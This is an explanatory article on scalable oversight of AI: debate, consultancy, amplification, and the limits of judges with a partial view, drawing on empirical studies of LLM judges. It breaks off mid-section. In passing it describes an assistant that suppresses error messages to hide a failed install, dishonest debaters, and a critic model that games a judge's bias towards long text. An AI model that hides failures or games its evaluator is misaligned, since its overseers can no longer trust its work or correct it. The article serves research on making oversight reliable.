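# Judges and critics with a limited view: what they can assess in AI debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling

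## What judges and critics are shown, and why it is not everything

Scalable oversight is a family of methods for supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. The supervisor may be a person or a weaker AI model. Usually, the supervisor scores or compares outputs, and training teaches the system to produce whatever scores well, including bad outputs that the supervisor rated highly by mistake.

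The term "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which treated the difficulty as a limited budget for oversight. Its example is a cleaning robot whose real reward is a detailed human evaluation of the room. Asking a person whether the room is clean takes less effort, and looking for visible dirt takes even less, but both miss things the full evaluation would have caught. Later definitions put more emphasis on ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) is concerned with systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) notes that human judges have both limited skills and limited time. The two limits are easy to confuse because a supervisor who lacks either skill or time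 ends up taking answers on trust.

Three roles recur in the proposals. The judge is the person or model whose verdict decides which answer wins. A critic points out flaws in an answer for the judge to weigh, but gives no verdict. A debater defends an answer against an opponent. In practice, the roles of critic and debater overlap. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to play both "Alice", who solves a mathematics problem, and "Bob", who attacks the solution before a weaker judge model. Bob is a critic because he has no answer to defend, but he and Alice compete for the judge's votes as debaters do. If a fraction r of the votes goes to Alice, Bob receives 1 − r. The critic in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is likewise closer to a verifier than to an advocate.

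### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic rules:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states its answer. The two answers may coincide.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

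"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater can think of nothing more that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge never hears a full comparison of the two places, including their beaches and February temperatures. The debaters follow one line of argument to its end, and if Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses because she has given up on Alaska. So the judge hears only a few of the relevant considerations, even when neither debater hides anything.

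Whether that selection is good enough depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. Where the claim holds, they hope that a debater trained on the judge's verdicts will learn honesty as its best strategy. The debates are then needed only for training, and afterwards a user can stop at step 2 and take the answer. Many experiments leave out the training. They run the game with fixed debaters and count how often the judge picks the right answer. They also usually assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, whereas the original game lets each debater choose.

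### Consultancy and direct answering

A judge's accuracy after a debate means little unless we know how well the same judge would have done without it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual comparison, called consultancy. A single consultant argues for one answer, which has an even chance of being wrong, and the judge asks questions before deciding. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers doubled the consultant's length limits so that a round of consultancy could hold as much text as a round of debate.

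Consultancy is meant to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method in which people's ratings of a model's outputs supply its reward. If the raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, that method trains the model to sound truthful. Consultancy makes the possible dishonesty explicit. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

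The resemblance is limited, since few people would keep an adviser who was wrong half the time. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for debate for this reason. They also add a version called open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which side to argue.

Direct answering is a more demanding comparison than consultancy. The judge sees the question and the candidate answers and gets no help. If the question is about a text, the experimenter can test the judge without the text, to find how well the judge does by guessing, and with it, to find roughly the best score one could hope for. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) calls these the naive judge and the expert judge. If debate does not raise a judge's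 score above the naive score, doing better than consultancy means little.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded people's beliefs about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics before and after they read a debate or went through a consultancy. They arranged for about half of the people to start from a false general belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate, but did not change detectably among those who went through a consultancy (51.25% before, 48.75% after).

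Two other proposals help the judge in different ways. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving each to a copy of an AI system, and combining the replies. The system then trains on the combined answers, which makes its copies more helpful in the next round.

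*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) introduced recursive reward modelling. A person trains an AI assistant on an easier task, and the assistant then helps that person evaluate a system learning a harder one. That system can in turn help evaluate the next one.

### What a view is

All of these schemes control what reaches the supervisor. The supervisor's view is everything they receive about a task before giving a verdict. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines this precisely. A function O turns the full situation s into an observation o = O(s). The supervisor receives o, forms a belief about which situations could have produced it, and judges based on that belief. (In the paper's general version, O gives probabilities of observations instead of a single one.) A view is partial in the relevant sense when O maps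 different situations to the same observation. The paper's example is a software assistant that can suppress error messages. A user who sees no error cannot tell whether the assistant left the machine untouched or tried an installation, failed and hid the message.

In a debate, the full situation has to include both the debaters' actions and incidental clues. The debaters' actions matter because they choose much of what the judge sees. As for incidental clues, Michael and colleagues noticed that the dishonest debater often took longer to write a speech, so their software held back each speech until both were ready. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, each debater reasons privately before writing, and neither the judge nor the opponent sees that reasoning.

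The view covers only what the judge is shown, not the judge's own knowledge or reasoning ability. This distinction lets us ask whether any given failure occurred because the view contained too little information or because the judge couldn't use the information it was given.

### Four reasons for a partial view

Sometimes the material is too large to show a judge in full. Irving and colleagues imagine asking whether a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky supports the theory of cosmic inflation, or which is the best article about cats on the whole internet. The answer can also be too long, as with a hundred-page summary of the effects of quantitative easing. They propose letting the debaters reveal small parts, and in their own experiment, an extreme case, the judge sees only a few pixels of an image. Christiano and colleagues suggest something similar for amplification, where a person asked about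 the largest risks in a hundred-page design document looks at pieces of it as needed.

In other cases the supervisor could look at everything, but checking it all would take too much work. Leike and colleagues use the example of a system learning to write fantasy novels. To reward the system properly, someone would have to read every novel, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop. A similar problem now arises in software. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They argue that the volume of AI work could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts could not understand. In leading open-source AI projects they found more code and fewer human review comments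 per line. They also found no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production.

Experimenters also hide material on purpose, to imitate a stronger AI. A useful test needs a question with a known answer and a judge who cannot already give it. Withholding a text from the judge is an easy way to arrange this. The debaters' extra knowledge then substitutes for better reasoning. Khan and colleagues give two practical reasons to hide the text: a judge with the same information as the debaters can ignore the debate and rely on its own expertise, and hiding the text lets the experimenter use the most capable model available as judge. Kenton and colleagues (2024) call this an artificial limit on the judge, and how well it imitates a real gap in ability is still disputed.

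Finally, a designer may limit what the judge sees to protect the judge or the training signal. Irving and colleagues suggest that if one debater constructs an answer with harmful consequences, the other can warn the judge while most of that answer stays hidden. A length limit can serve the same purpose. When Kenton and colleagues put no word limit on critiques, Bob wrote longer and longer ones and won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias towards long text. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but also cut short some explanations that might have helped.

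### The story the judge may not read

For example, a judge must answer a question about a short story of about 5,000 words by choosing between two answers, one of which is correct. The judge is not allowed to read the story. Two AI systems have read it, and each argues for a different answer. They may quote from the story, and software marks a quote as verified if it appears word for word in the text. The judge's view consists of the question, the two answers, the arguments and the quotes, and the rest of the story is hidden information.

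Researchers have run many versions of this, mostly with a collection of reading-comprehension questions called QuALITY. Michael and colleagues used human debaters and science-fiction stories, so that general knowledge would be of little use to the judge. It did help little, since in 91% of the debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Each debater could quote at most 250 characters per turn, so a round could reveal about 1.8% of an average story. The scoring rule discouraged judges from prolonging the debate until the debaters had quoted the whole story. Judges scored log₂ p − 0.05t, where p is the probability they finally gave the correct answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round.

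If a judge could answer correctly after spending an hour reading the story, the judge had lacked only information. That is very nearly the situation in the study just described, because the same 19 people served as debaters and as judges. A person who was the expert on one story was the non-expert on the next, and was just as intelligent in both roles.

If the story is replaced with a proof in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied, the judge can read every line and still be unable to say whether the proof is sound. This judge lacks skill, so revealing more text would not help, though a good explanation might. Some experiments study this second limitation. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, and has to verify the answer. Other cases combine both limitations. Carro and colleagues withheld no text and relied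 on their debaters being more capable than the judges, but a person who believes that supersonic airliners never existed lacks a fact as well as expertise.

### Sandwiching

Sandwiching is the usual way to test whether an oversight method works on questions the supervisor cannot answer. It places the AI system between two groups of people, non-experts and experts. In Bowman and colleagues' description, the non-experts lack some skill or knowledge the task requires. The model has most of it but cannot be relied on to use it as the non-experts wish. The experts could do the task properly, but they take no part until the end, when they judge how well the non-experts did. In their example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature, and clinicians then assess the result. *Steering LLMs via Scalable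 Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the same arrangement for software, with a user who can neither fully specify nor reliably check the program an AI writes.

A natural measure of success is then the share of the gap between non-expert and expert accuracy that the method closes. Suppose the judge in the story example would be right 50% of the time unaided and 90% of the time after reading the story. A debate that raises the judge's accuracy to 80% closes 30 points of the 40-point gap, or three quarters. Most studies simplify further by replacing the experts with an answer key.

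The hope is that a method that helps non-experts perform at expert level would also help experts perform above their own level. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) presents success in a sandwiching experiment as evidence for this. The inference is an extrapolation, because nobody can supply reference answers above expert level.

A sandwiching experiment also fails if the non-experts know too much. Bowman and colleagues let participants open the story, which usually takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but gave them only five minutes. One of the five participants scored 89% without help from the model, against 49% for the others, and beat the model's best result. The researchers excluded that person from the analysis.

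## What can be told apart from a partial view

When two situations deserve different verdicts, a judge can get both right only if it can see a difference between them. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) give an example in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. A user asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge model read the reply three times without the passages and found nothing wrong each time. When it could also read the passages, it flagged the reply.

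The reply would have been correct if the passages had contained no prices. A judge who sees only the reply can't tell the two cases apart, so any fixed verdict is wrong in one of them. Guessing doesn't help, because a judge who flags the reply with probability q is right with probability q when the passages contain a price and 1 − q when they don't, which averages to one half.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves the general version in one line. As before, O(s) is the view that situation s produces, and the judge's verdict is a function g of that view. If two situations produce the same view, so that O(s) = O(s′), then they receive the same verdict, g(O(s)) = g(O(s′)), however sophisticated g is.

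A view can still leave out a great deal. Kumar and colleagues call a compressed version of the material adequate if, whenever two situations look the same in it, every possible output deserves the same verdict in both. To catch the mistake about the house extension, the judge needs one sentence that gives a price. But an adequate version must work for every output the judge might have to assess, and a reply about planning permission would require a different sentence.

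### The best possible score

Most views don't settle the verdict and only shift the odds. The best accuracy any judge can reach from a given kind of view is then

best accuracy = Σₒ maxᵥ P(v, o)

Here o runs over the possible views, v runs over the verdicts, and P(v, o) is the probability that the judge sees o and v is the right verdict. The judge has to choose one verdict for each view. Choosing v on seeing o adds P(v, o) to its accuracy, so it does best by always choosing the verdict with the larger joint probability.

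Suppose a judge has to decide whether summaries are faithful to their source, and 70% of them are. 90% of the faithful summaries and 80% of the unfaithful ones read fluently. The upper half of the table shows what the judge can do with the summary alone. In the lower half, the judge also sees a source passage that contradicts 75% of the unfaithful summaries and none of the faithful ones.

| The judge's view | Faithful | Unfaithful | Best verdict | Adds to accuracy |
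|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only: fluent | 0.63 | 0.24 | faithful | 0.63 |
| Text only: clumsy | 0.07 | 0.06 | faithful | 0.07 |
| With source: contradiction | 0 | 0.225 | unfaithful | 0.225 |
| With source: no contradiction | 0.70 | 0.075 | faithful | 0.70 |

A judge who sees the text alone can score at best 0.63 + 0.07 = 0.70, the same as by answering "faithful" every time. Fluency is some evidence of faithfulness, since 46% of the clumsy summaries are unfaithful against 28% of the fluent ones, but "faithful" is still the best verdict for both groups because both figures are below half. With the source, the best score rises to 0.925. The remaining 0.075 consists of unfaithful summaries that the passage does not contradict, which no judge with this view can reliably identify.

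The score of 0.70 looks good only because most of the summaries are faithful. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of faithful summaries the judge accepts and the share of unfaithful ones it flags. A judge that always says "faithful" then scores 0.5, the same as chance. A judge that flags every clumsy summary scores 0.55, and one that flags every contradiction scores 0.875.

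A better judge cannot get past the ceiling because, by the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, processing a fixed view cannot add information about the situation. The judge can reason for longer, summarise the view, or pass it to a larger model that sees the same thing. These steps may blur distinctions in the view, and they cannot add any that it lacks. Extra material can never lower the ceiling, because an ideal judge can ignore it, though real judges often fail to do so.

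Collecting more verdicts doesn't help either. In *NL-PAC*, Anahtarci (2026) considers a model that learns from the labels of an AI supervisor whose instructions have more than one reading. For example, an instruction to label comments as toxic or safe leaves open whether the sarcastic "That was a brilliant move, genius" counts as toxic. Suppose two readings disagree on a fraction D of comments, and the labels would look the same whichever reading the designer intended. The trained model can agree with at most one reading on each disputed comment, so its error rates under the two readings add up to at least D, and at least one of them is D/2 or more. This bound holds however many labels the model learns from.

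The formula treats the judge's views as given, but in a debate the opponents choose what the judge sees, so the probabilities depend on their strategies.

### The same judge with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues measured how much the missing material impairs judging in practice. On seven public datasets, they compared a "blind" judge, which saw the output, with an "informed" judge, which also saw whatever the output was supposed to respect. The model, prompt and scoring were otherwise the same.

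| Dataset | Output to assess | What only the informed judge saw |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | answers, data descriptions, summaries | the retrieved passages |
| WMT-MQM | translations | the original sentence |
| FRANK | news summaries | the article |
| LLM-AggreFact | factual claims | the source document |
| HaluEval | answers, dialogue replies, summaries | the supporting knowledge |
| IFEval | responses to detailed instructions | the instruction |
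| GSM8K | solutions to arithmetic problems | the problem |

On IFEval and GSM8K, the blind judge did not see the task. On IFEval it got a list of the kinds of constraint an instruction might contain, but in the revision experiments described below it did not get that list either. Judges in real use normally see at least the user's request, so the HaluEval condition is more realistic, because the blind judge saw the question or the dialogue so far.

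LLM-AggreFact gives the clearest result because the judge only has to decide whether each claim is supported, and people have already labelled the claims. On a sample of 1,100 claims, three judges had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The document helped in all eleven parts of the dataset.

The three judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, depending on whether one counts input or output text, yet their blind scores differed by at most 0.022. On RAGTruth, Opus without the source had an F1 of 0.217, while Gemini Flash with the source had 0.336. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that are correct. Kumar and colleagues warn that a plateau across three models does not prove that capability is useless to a blind judge.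 The warning is justified, because a stronger judge can get more out of the same view, up to the ceiling. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, compared a wider spread of models by asking them to grade answers about solar cells from the question and answer alone. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the answer key on 84.9% of answers, and the small open model Qwen3-14B on 55.2%.

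The blind judge missed errors in the house-extension case, but more often it flagged correct statements. Without a source, a judge asked to look for mistakes can find something suspicious almost anywhere. On FRANK, the blind judge flagged 93% of the sentences with errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. Giving it the article cut false alarms to 31% and slightly reduced the share of errors it found.

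When judges write free-text complaints, the number of errors they find is hard to measure. On RAGTruth, under a lenient method of matching complaints to errors, the blind judge found 65% of the errors and the informed judge found 91%. Under a strict method that counted any overlap with quoted text, the figures were 95% and 92%, so the informed judge's advantage disappeared. The LLM-AggreFact result avoids this problem and deserves more weight.

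The source did not always help. The gain was 0.025 on HaluEval dialogues and 0.011 on its long-document summaries, both within the margin of error. For translations from English into German and Russian, the judge found 7 to 11 percentage points fewer errors when it had the original sentence. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge then focused more on meaning and less on other faults. Overall, the source helped most with errors whose evidence lay outside the output.

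Finer predictions did much worse. The researchers took their framework from W. Ross Ashby's cybernetics, which treats a judge as a regulator that needs information about the disturbances it must correct. They wrote down 83 predictions in advance, in a private repository whose dates outsiders cannot check. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met their criterion for success and 50 went in the predicted direction, and most of the quantitative predictions from the theory failed. For example, they estimated how much information each source carried about the answer and expected the judge's gain to rise with it, but the correlation was 0.02. These failures don't refute the indistinguishability limit, which follows from logic, but they show that knowing the limit does little to help predict how far below it a real judge will fall.

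### How much material, and which

In an experiment with 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text. The judge's recall, the share of real errors it found, was 0.908, compared with 0.927 when it saw the whole source. But false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result did not meet the standard they had set. It also comes from a single run with one judge. Selecting the nearest sentences requires access to the whole source, so another person or system has to do it for the judge.

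Giving a judge the wrong source can be worse than giving it none. When the judge received a source for a different question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. It also found more errors, probably because it flagged more text. Placing the right source among ten irrelevant documents did far less harm, lowering recall by about 5 points.

Relevant material helps a judge little if it lacks the facts needed to check an answer. Han and colleagues computed the answers to 755 questions from 45,441 records of experimental solar cells. Claude Opus 5.5 graded answers with the computed key, with up to eight retrieved passages, or with neither. Its agreement with the truth, corrected for chance (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing), was 0.982 with the key, 0.576 with the passages and 0.557 with neither. Many of the questions concerned medians, trends or counts across many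 papers, and a handful of passages is not enough to verify a median taken over hundreds of devices.

An answer key helps so much in that study because each question has one right answer. On FRANK, where many different summaries of an article are acceptable, a correct reference summary made the judge less accurate. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 with the article to 0.618 when Kumar and colleagues added a human-written summary, and the share of correct sentences it wrongly flagged rose from 31% to 70%. With the reference summary alone, the judge scored 0.552, slightly below the blind judge's 0.565. This is probably because the judge treats faithful sentences as unsupported when they cover something the reference summary leaves out. On HaluEval questions with a single correct answer, a reference answer raised the score to 0.919, above the 0.852 the judge reached with the supporting knowledge.

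*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found the same division with other judges. A reference answer brought a small judge model to 88.0% accuracy on a benchmark of questions with definite answers. On a test of precise instruction following, where many responses could be correct, the same model scored 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

An ideal judge would have ignored the reference summary wherever it misled. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, isolated this failure using internet technical standards. Judges had to notice when an answer cited a standard that a newer one had replaced, and they could see the titles, dates and abstracts of both. In some runs they also saw a line from a register of replacements. The researchers had deleted 24 replacements from the register, so it wrongly listed those old standards as in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23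 of these 24 outdated citations without the register but only one with it. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. Changing the entry to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. Warning the judges that the register was incomplete restored most of the catches these three models had lost, but it also brought back false alarms.

### What the judge already knows

A judge can also use background knowledge to distinguish situations that look the same in the view. This helps when the judge could have learned the hidden fact elsewhere. For example, a judge may well know roughly what a house extension costs, but it cannot know from memory whether three particular passages mention the price. Strictly, the sum in the accuracy formula should therefore run over pairs of a view and what the judge remembers.

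Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, model a judge that has only this source to rely on. The judge privately works out its own answer and accepts the candidate's answer if the two agree. Suppose there are k possible answers and the judge's own answer is right with probability c. It accepts a correct answer with probability c. If its mistakes are spread evenly, it accepts a given wrong answer with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). The chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, counting ties as half, is then

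AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

With four options, a judge that is right 25% of the time scores 0.5, which is chance, and one that is right 70% of the time scores 0.8. A judge is useful only if its accuracy, c, is greater than 1/k, where k is the number of options. Even that may not be enough, because the judge and the system it assesses may have learned the same misconceptions. If the 70% judge always falls for the same wrong answer as the system, its score drops from 0.8 to 0.7. In tests, judges were at chance on research mathematics and usable on factual and graduate science questions. The model leaves out cases where checking is easier than solving, such as verifying the units or one step of a proof.

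Background knowledge can also mislead a judge. When Kumar and colleagues removed the question from HaluEval items and left only the answer, the blind judge's balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790, though they had expected it to fall. The judge wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it didn't. The researchers suggest that the question led the judge to form its own belief about the answer and reject answers that differed. The two prompts were also worded differently, so this explanation remains a guess.

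The same preference appears even when the judge is given a reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference provided. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at this simple matching task fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Larger models were not consistently better, but GPT-5 never lost more than three points. *Task Matters* (2025) also found GPT-4o leaning towards its own knowledge, in a small comparison with human graders. It suggests that stronger models may be worse, but the GPT-5 result is more direct evidence and suggests the opposite.

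This kind of stubbornness protects a judge with a partial view from a false document when the judge's memory is right, but it also makes the judge discard the one piece of evidence that could have corrected its memory when that memory is wrong.

### Acting on a blind judge's feedback

So far, a wrong verdict has only lowered accuracy. Kumar and colleagues also sent the judge's complaints back to the model that wrote the output and asked it to revise. On IFEval, they used 1,080 responses to instructions containing 1,664 constraints, such as a word limit or a required keyword. A program, not a judge, counted how many constraints each response met before and after one revision. They ran smaller versions of the experiment on HaluEval questions and GSM8K problems.

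| Feedback | IFEval: constraints met | HaluEval: correct answers | GSM8K: correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only "revise" | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Checker's verdict | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the blind judge's feedback was clearly worse than none. When simply asked to revise, the models fixed 98 constraints and broke 56. With the blind judge's complaints, they fixed 90 and broke 331. Of the 331 broken constraints, the judge had wrongly complained about 185, and the other 146 were side effects of other changes. When the researchers repeated the process on 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 73% after one round and to 68% after three.

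All the revising models could read the instruction, but the blind judge could not, so the models that received its advice were following a judge that knew less about the task than they did. To make the comparison more realistic, Kumar and colleagues let the judge see the user's request with the constraints removed, as if those were in a separate system prompt. Revising on the judge's advice still lowered the share of constraints met by 8 points, whereas a bare request to revise raised it by about 6 on the same responses.

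The other two datasets support a weaker claim. On HaluEval, the blind judge was about as harmful as the bare request. On GSM8K, the bare request was by far the worst option, perhaps because a model that has finished an arithmetic problem has no new information to consult and starts changing correct answers. The blind judge did not improve on the starting point on any of the three datasets, whether the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5.

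Critics that could see the whole task did not always give useful feedback. When shown the full arithmetic problem, Haiku made complaints that raised the share of correct solutions by about 6 percentage points. Gemini's complaints led to 23 wrong solutions becoming correct and 29 correct ones becoming wrong, so it could not reliably tell the two apart even with the full problem.

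## When a few revealed facts can settle a question

Ten clauses picked at random from a thousand-clause contract tell a judge almost nothing about the other 990. Ten clauses picked by an opposing lawyer who has read the whole contract may tell the judge a great deal. In a debate, the parties who choose the judge's view are competing for the verdict, and the hope is that this lets a small view decide a large question. The argument has four premises:

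1. The debaters cannot fake the facts they reveal.
2. Both debaters know the whole of the material, including where any mistake lies.
3. They can narrow their disagreement to a few facts that the judge can check.
4. The judge draws the right conclusion from those facts.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI has written a large change to a program, and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes only the step where the code calls a library function. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up which version is installed.

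If the reviewer could forge the version number, looking it up would be useless. Irving and colleagues make the same point with a coin toss, where debating whether the coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the result. The judge also has to infer a verdict on the whole program from the version number. That inference is sound only because the debaters conceded every other point, so it is unsound if a debater conceded one out of ignorance.

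### Counting primes by halving

Irving and colleagues show how the narrowing can work exactly, using the question of how many prime numbers lie below some limit. If the limit is 16, the correct answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. She must then give a count for each half of the range, and Bob points to a half she has miscounted.

| Range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the halves | Bob disputes |
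|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the count above it, and finally that 15 is not prime. Alice could have put the error somewhere else, but she could not have avoided it, because two correct counts would add up to the correct total. If she had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no false count to point to.

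If the limit is 2ⁿ, it takes n halvings to reach a single number. For n = 100, the range holds more than 10³⁰ numbers, but the judge does only a hundred additions and tests one number. The same method works for a long simulation, provided it has no randomness. Alice states the result after half the steps and after all of them, Bob says which half is wrong, and they keep halving the disputed part until they disagree about a single step.

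Bob has the harder job. He needs the correct count for every range Alice mentions to know which half she miscounted, and the fastest known way to count the primes up to 2ⁿ takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps.

### The analogy with PSPACE

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues use it to describe how far debate could extend what a judge can assess. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

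If H answers questions alone, it can solve problems in P. If an adviser proposes a solution x and H only checks it, H can solve problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. In a two-turn debate, Alice wins if she can name an x that Bob cannot refute with any reply y, so H can decide statements of the form "there is an x such that for all y, H(q, x, y) holds". Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. Counting primes is in PSPACE because a computer can go through the numbers one by one and store only a running total.

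Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. They call this only an analogy, and the caution is justified because the theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power and lets the designer choose a judge to suit the problem, whereas a real debate must rely on human judges as they are. The result does show that a judge's limits need not cap what the judge can supervise, provided the debaters are strong enough to play perfectly.

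### When debaters can only reveal facts

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a more restricted game called feature debate. The world is a list of features w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, each a number between 0 and 1. A question is a function f of these features, and its answer is the function's value, also between 0 and 1. Both debaters see the whole list, and each gives an answer. They then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. They never lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it.

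The judge knows how likely each possible world was at the outset. At the end it computes a posterior mean, the average value of f over all the worlds that fit what it has seen:

f̂ = E[ f | revealed features ]

A debater gains when f̂ is close to its own answer and far from its opponent's. The debater with the higher answer therefore reveals features that push f̂ up, and the other pushes it down. If both play perfectly, f̂ ends at one of two values, depending on who speaks first:

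low = max min max min … f̂ (the first speaker wants f̂ high)

high = min max min max … f̂ (the first speaker wants f̂ low)

Each "max" or "min" is one debater's choice of a feature, and there are 2N choices in total. The last speaker has an advantage, so "low" is never greater than "high". Kovařík and Carey prove that the best opening answers are exactly the numbers from low to high. The game rewards the truth when low and high both equal the true value of f.

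The revealed facts can settle the question whenever the answer depends on at most N features, because either debater can then reveal all of them, whatever the opponent does. This is no longer guaranteed with N + 1 relevant features. Suppose the question is whether N + 1 independent conditions all hold, and they do. The honest debater reveals N of them, while the opponent reveals only irrelevant features. One condition remains unseen, so f̂ equals the probability p that the judge gave it beforehand. The error is 1 − p, which is close to the maximum if the judge thought the condition unlikely.

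Parity is an even harder case. The question is whether the number of ones among K bits is odd, and each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A judge who has seen 999 of 1,000 bits is as uncertain as one who has seen none, because the missing bit decides the answer and is as likely to be 1 as 0. If the judge's view leaves out any bit, f̂ stays at one half. Unless one debater can reveal all K bits, the best opening answer is "one half", which is always wrong because the true answer is either 0 or 1.

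If ones are rare in the judge's experience but every bit happens to be 1, the judge expects no more ones after each revealed bit. It is therefore nearly sure of the current parity until the next bit reverses its opinion, so whoever speaks last wins. Kovařík and Carey derive a practical test from cases like this. If swapping the order of the speakers changes f̂ by δ, the worst error under optimal play is at least δ/2, so a debate in which the order matters a lot is probably not tracking the truth.

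Parity is easy, though, once the debaters are allowed to make claims about groups of bits. Alice states the parity of 1,024 bits and of each half, Bob picks the half she got wrong, and after ten halvings the judge looks at a single bit. That bit would be worthless on its own, but it settles the question because Alice has committed herself to a chain of claims that the judge can accept or reject based on it. Kovařík and Carey left such commitments out of their model to keep it simple, but they think debate's success depends on them.

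They also analyse questions that people would settle by weighing pros and cons. If the features are independent pieces of evidence, each one adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". Each debater reveals its N strongest pieces, in any order. The judge's error, in log-odds, is the difference between the total amounts of evidence the two sides left unrevealed.

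That difference can be large. Suppose three arguments for "yes" are worth 2 each and thirty arguments for "no" are worth 0.5 each. Starting from even odds, a judge who saw everything would reach 6 − 15 = −9 and be almost certain of "no". With N = 3, the judge sees 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 and is 99% sure of "yes". The debaters were honest about every fact and the judge did the arithmetic correctly, but the debate was too short to include all the small points that made up the case for "no".

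### What an accuser's silence tells the judge

The judge in feature debate treats the revealed features as if they had turned up by chance and ignores why a debater chose them. The contract example shows how much this matters.

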